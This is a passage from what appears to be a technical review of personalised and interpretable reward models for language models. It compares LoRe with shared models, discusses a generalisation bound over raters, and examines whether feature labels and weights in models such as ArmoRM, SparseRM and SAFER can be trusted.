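With five or fewer comparisons, the personal version did worse than the shared model, so a developer would need to start with shared weights and switch to personal ones later. The personal version's advantage also held in best-of-n sampling. New people more often preferred the response chosen by the personal reward than the one chosen by the shared model, and this difference grew as the number of candidates rose to 40.

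*LoRe*, by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), uses the same formula but learns the features as weighted sums of the 4,096 entries of a frozen hidden state. It uses the number of features, between 2 and 50, that works best on validation data. Each person's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The table shows accuracy for people who were not in the training data.

| Dataset | Comparisons per new person | Shared model | LoRe |
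|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, similar users | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM users are artificial. Their rewards are weighted averages of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. The other two datasets contain real people's choices. PRISM is the stronger test, with 643 new people drawn from an international group who talked to 21 language models. The Reddit test had only 20 new people, and LoRe's advantage there fell from 6.2 points when each training user supplied 100 comparisons to 2.4 points when each supplied 150.

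The two studies seem to disagree about whether features learned without distinguishing people are enough for personalisation. Barreto and colleagues froze the shared reward model and refitted its final layer for each new person. With ten comparisons, this reached only 62.9%, and they concluded that such features could not capture the differences between people. But LoRe's features also come from a frozen reward model of this kind, and they worked well.

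The number of weights may explain part of the difference. The refitted layer had 1,024 weights fitted to ten comparisons, whereas LoRe first uses everyone's comparisons to find a few useful combinations. The simulated people also cared about properties such as alliteration and the share of vowels, which an ordinary reward model is unlikely to represent.

Shared features can miss what a new person cares about if too few people contributed to them. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a reward model's loss on the training data and its average loss over the whole population. For m raters who each supply n comparisons, the gap is at most

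(1/3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18·g·m·(V_within/n + V_between) ) ]

where g = ln(2/δ) and δ is the permitted chance of failure. V_within measures how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, and V_between how much the average loss varies between people. More comparisons per person reduce only the first of these. With both set to 0.04 and δ to 5%, 100 comparisons from each of 60 people give a bound of 0.094, while one comparison from each of 6,000 people gives 0.010.

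As in the robot experiments, a few comparisons can't show that a feature is missing, because 32 freely chosen weights can almost always fit ten comparisons perfectly.

### Labels and changing weights

Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue that readable rewards let people check whether a reward model judges responses for the right reasons. In their example, a score comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length, and a developer who sees this can set the weight on length to zero. This works only if the helpfulness score doesn't also measure length. In ArmoRM, most attributes correlated with verbosity, so removing the verbosity attribute would have left much of verbosity's influence in place.

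Labels for autoencoder features have a similar problem. *SparseRM* (2025) picked the ten features that best separated truthful from untruthful answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Four had labels directly about whether a statement was correct. Others had labels such as joking and pranks, or concluding and summarising. Such features may help predict truthfulness on this dataset, but a reward that relied on them could give the wrong score to an accurate joke or a false summary.

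One way to test a feature's label is to act on it and observe the effect. *SAFER* (2025) rates a reward model's features for relevance to safety and uses the highest-rated ones to decide which training comparisons to corrupt or clean. If the labels are right, these changes should alter how the reward model treats unsafe responses more than random changes would. *SAFER* reports that the features are effective for choosing which comparisons to corrupt and which to clean. This is better evidence than a plausible label, but it doesn't show that the features cover every kind of unsafe response.

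Finding where a preference arises in the network is weaker evidence, because it does not test whether the attribute's name is correct. *reward-lens* (2026) measured the depth at which the score difference between two responses first reached half its final size. In an ordinary reward model, this happened about 90% of the way through the network for every kind of preference. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier on average, and the depth varied widely from one pair to another, even for pairs that tested the same attribute.

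In personalised models, the features may not have individual meanings. If the weights are unrestricted, different mixtures of the features fit the choices equally well, as with the home and water features in the grid simulation. For example, 2 × detail + 1 × warmth equals 1.5 × (detail + warmth) + 0.5 × (detail − warmth), so we can't assume that one weight is "how much this person values warmth". LoRe limits the weights, which rules out some of the alternative mixtures but not necessarily all.

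The weights also change with the training data, even when the features are fixed. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, the choice of comparisons determined which signals the linear layer extracted from the same frozen network, and models with similar benchmark scores had different specialities. Retraining on checked outputs from the captioning model made the reward better at picking captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy. A developer who had inspected the weights would have to inspect them again after this retraining.

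Personal weights can make up for some changes in the population. Barreto and colleagues trained on raters whose preferences were distributed differently from the new users' preferences. Both the shared and the personal rewards became less accurate, but the shared reward lost much more accuracy because only the personal version could refit its weights to each user.
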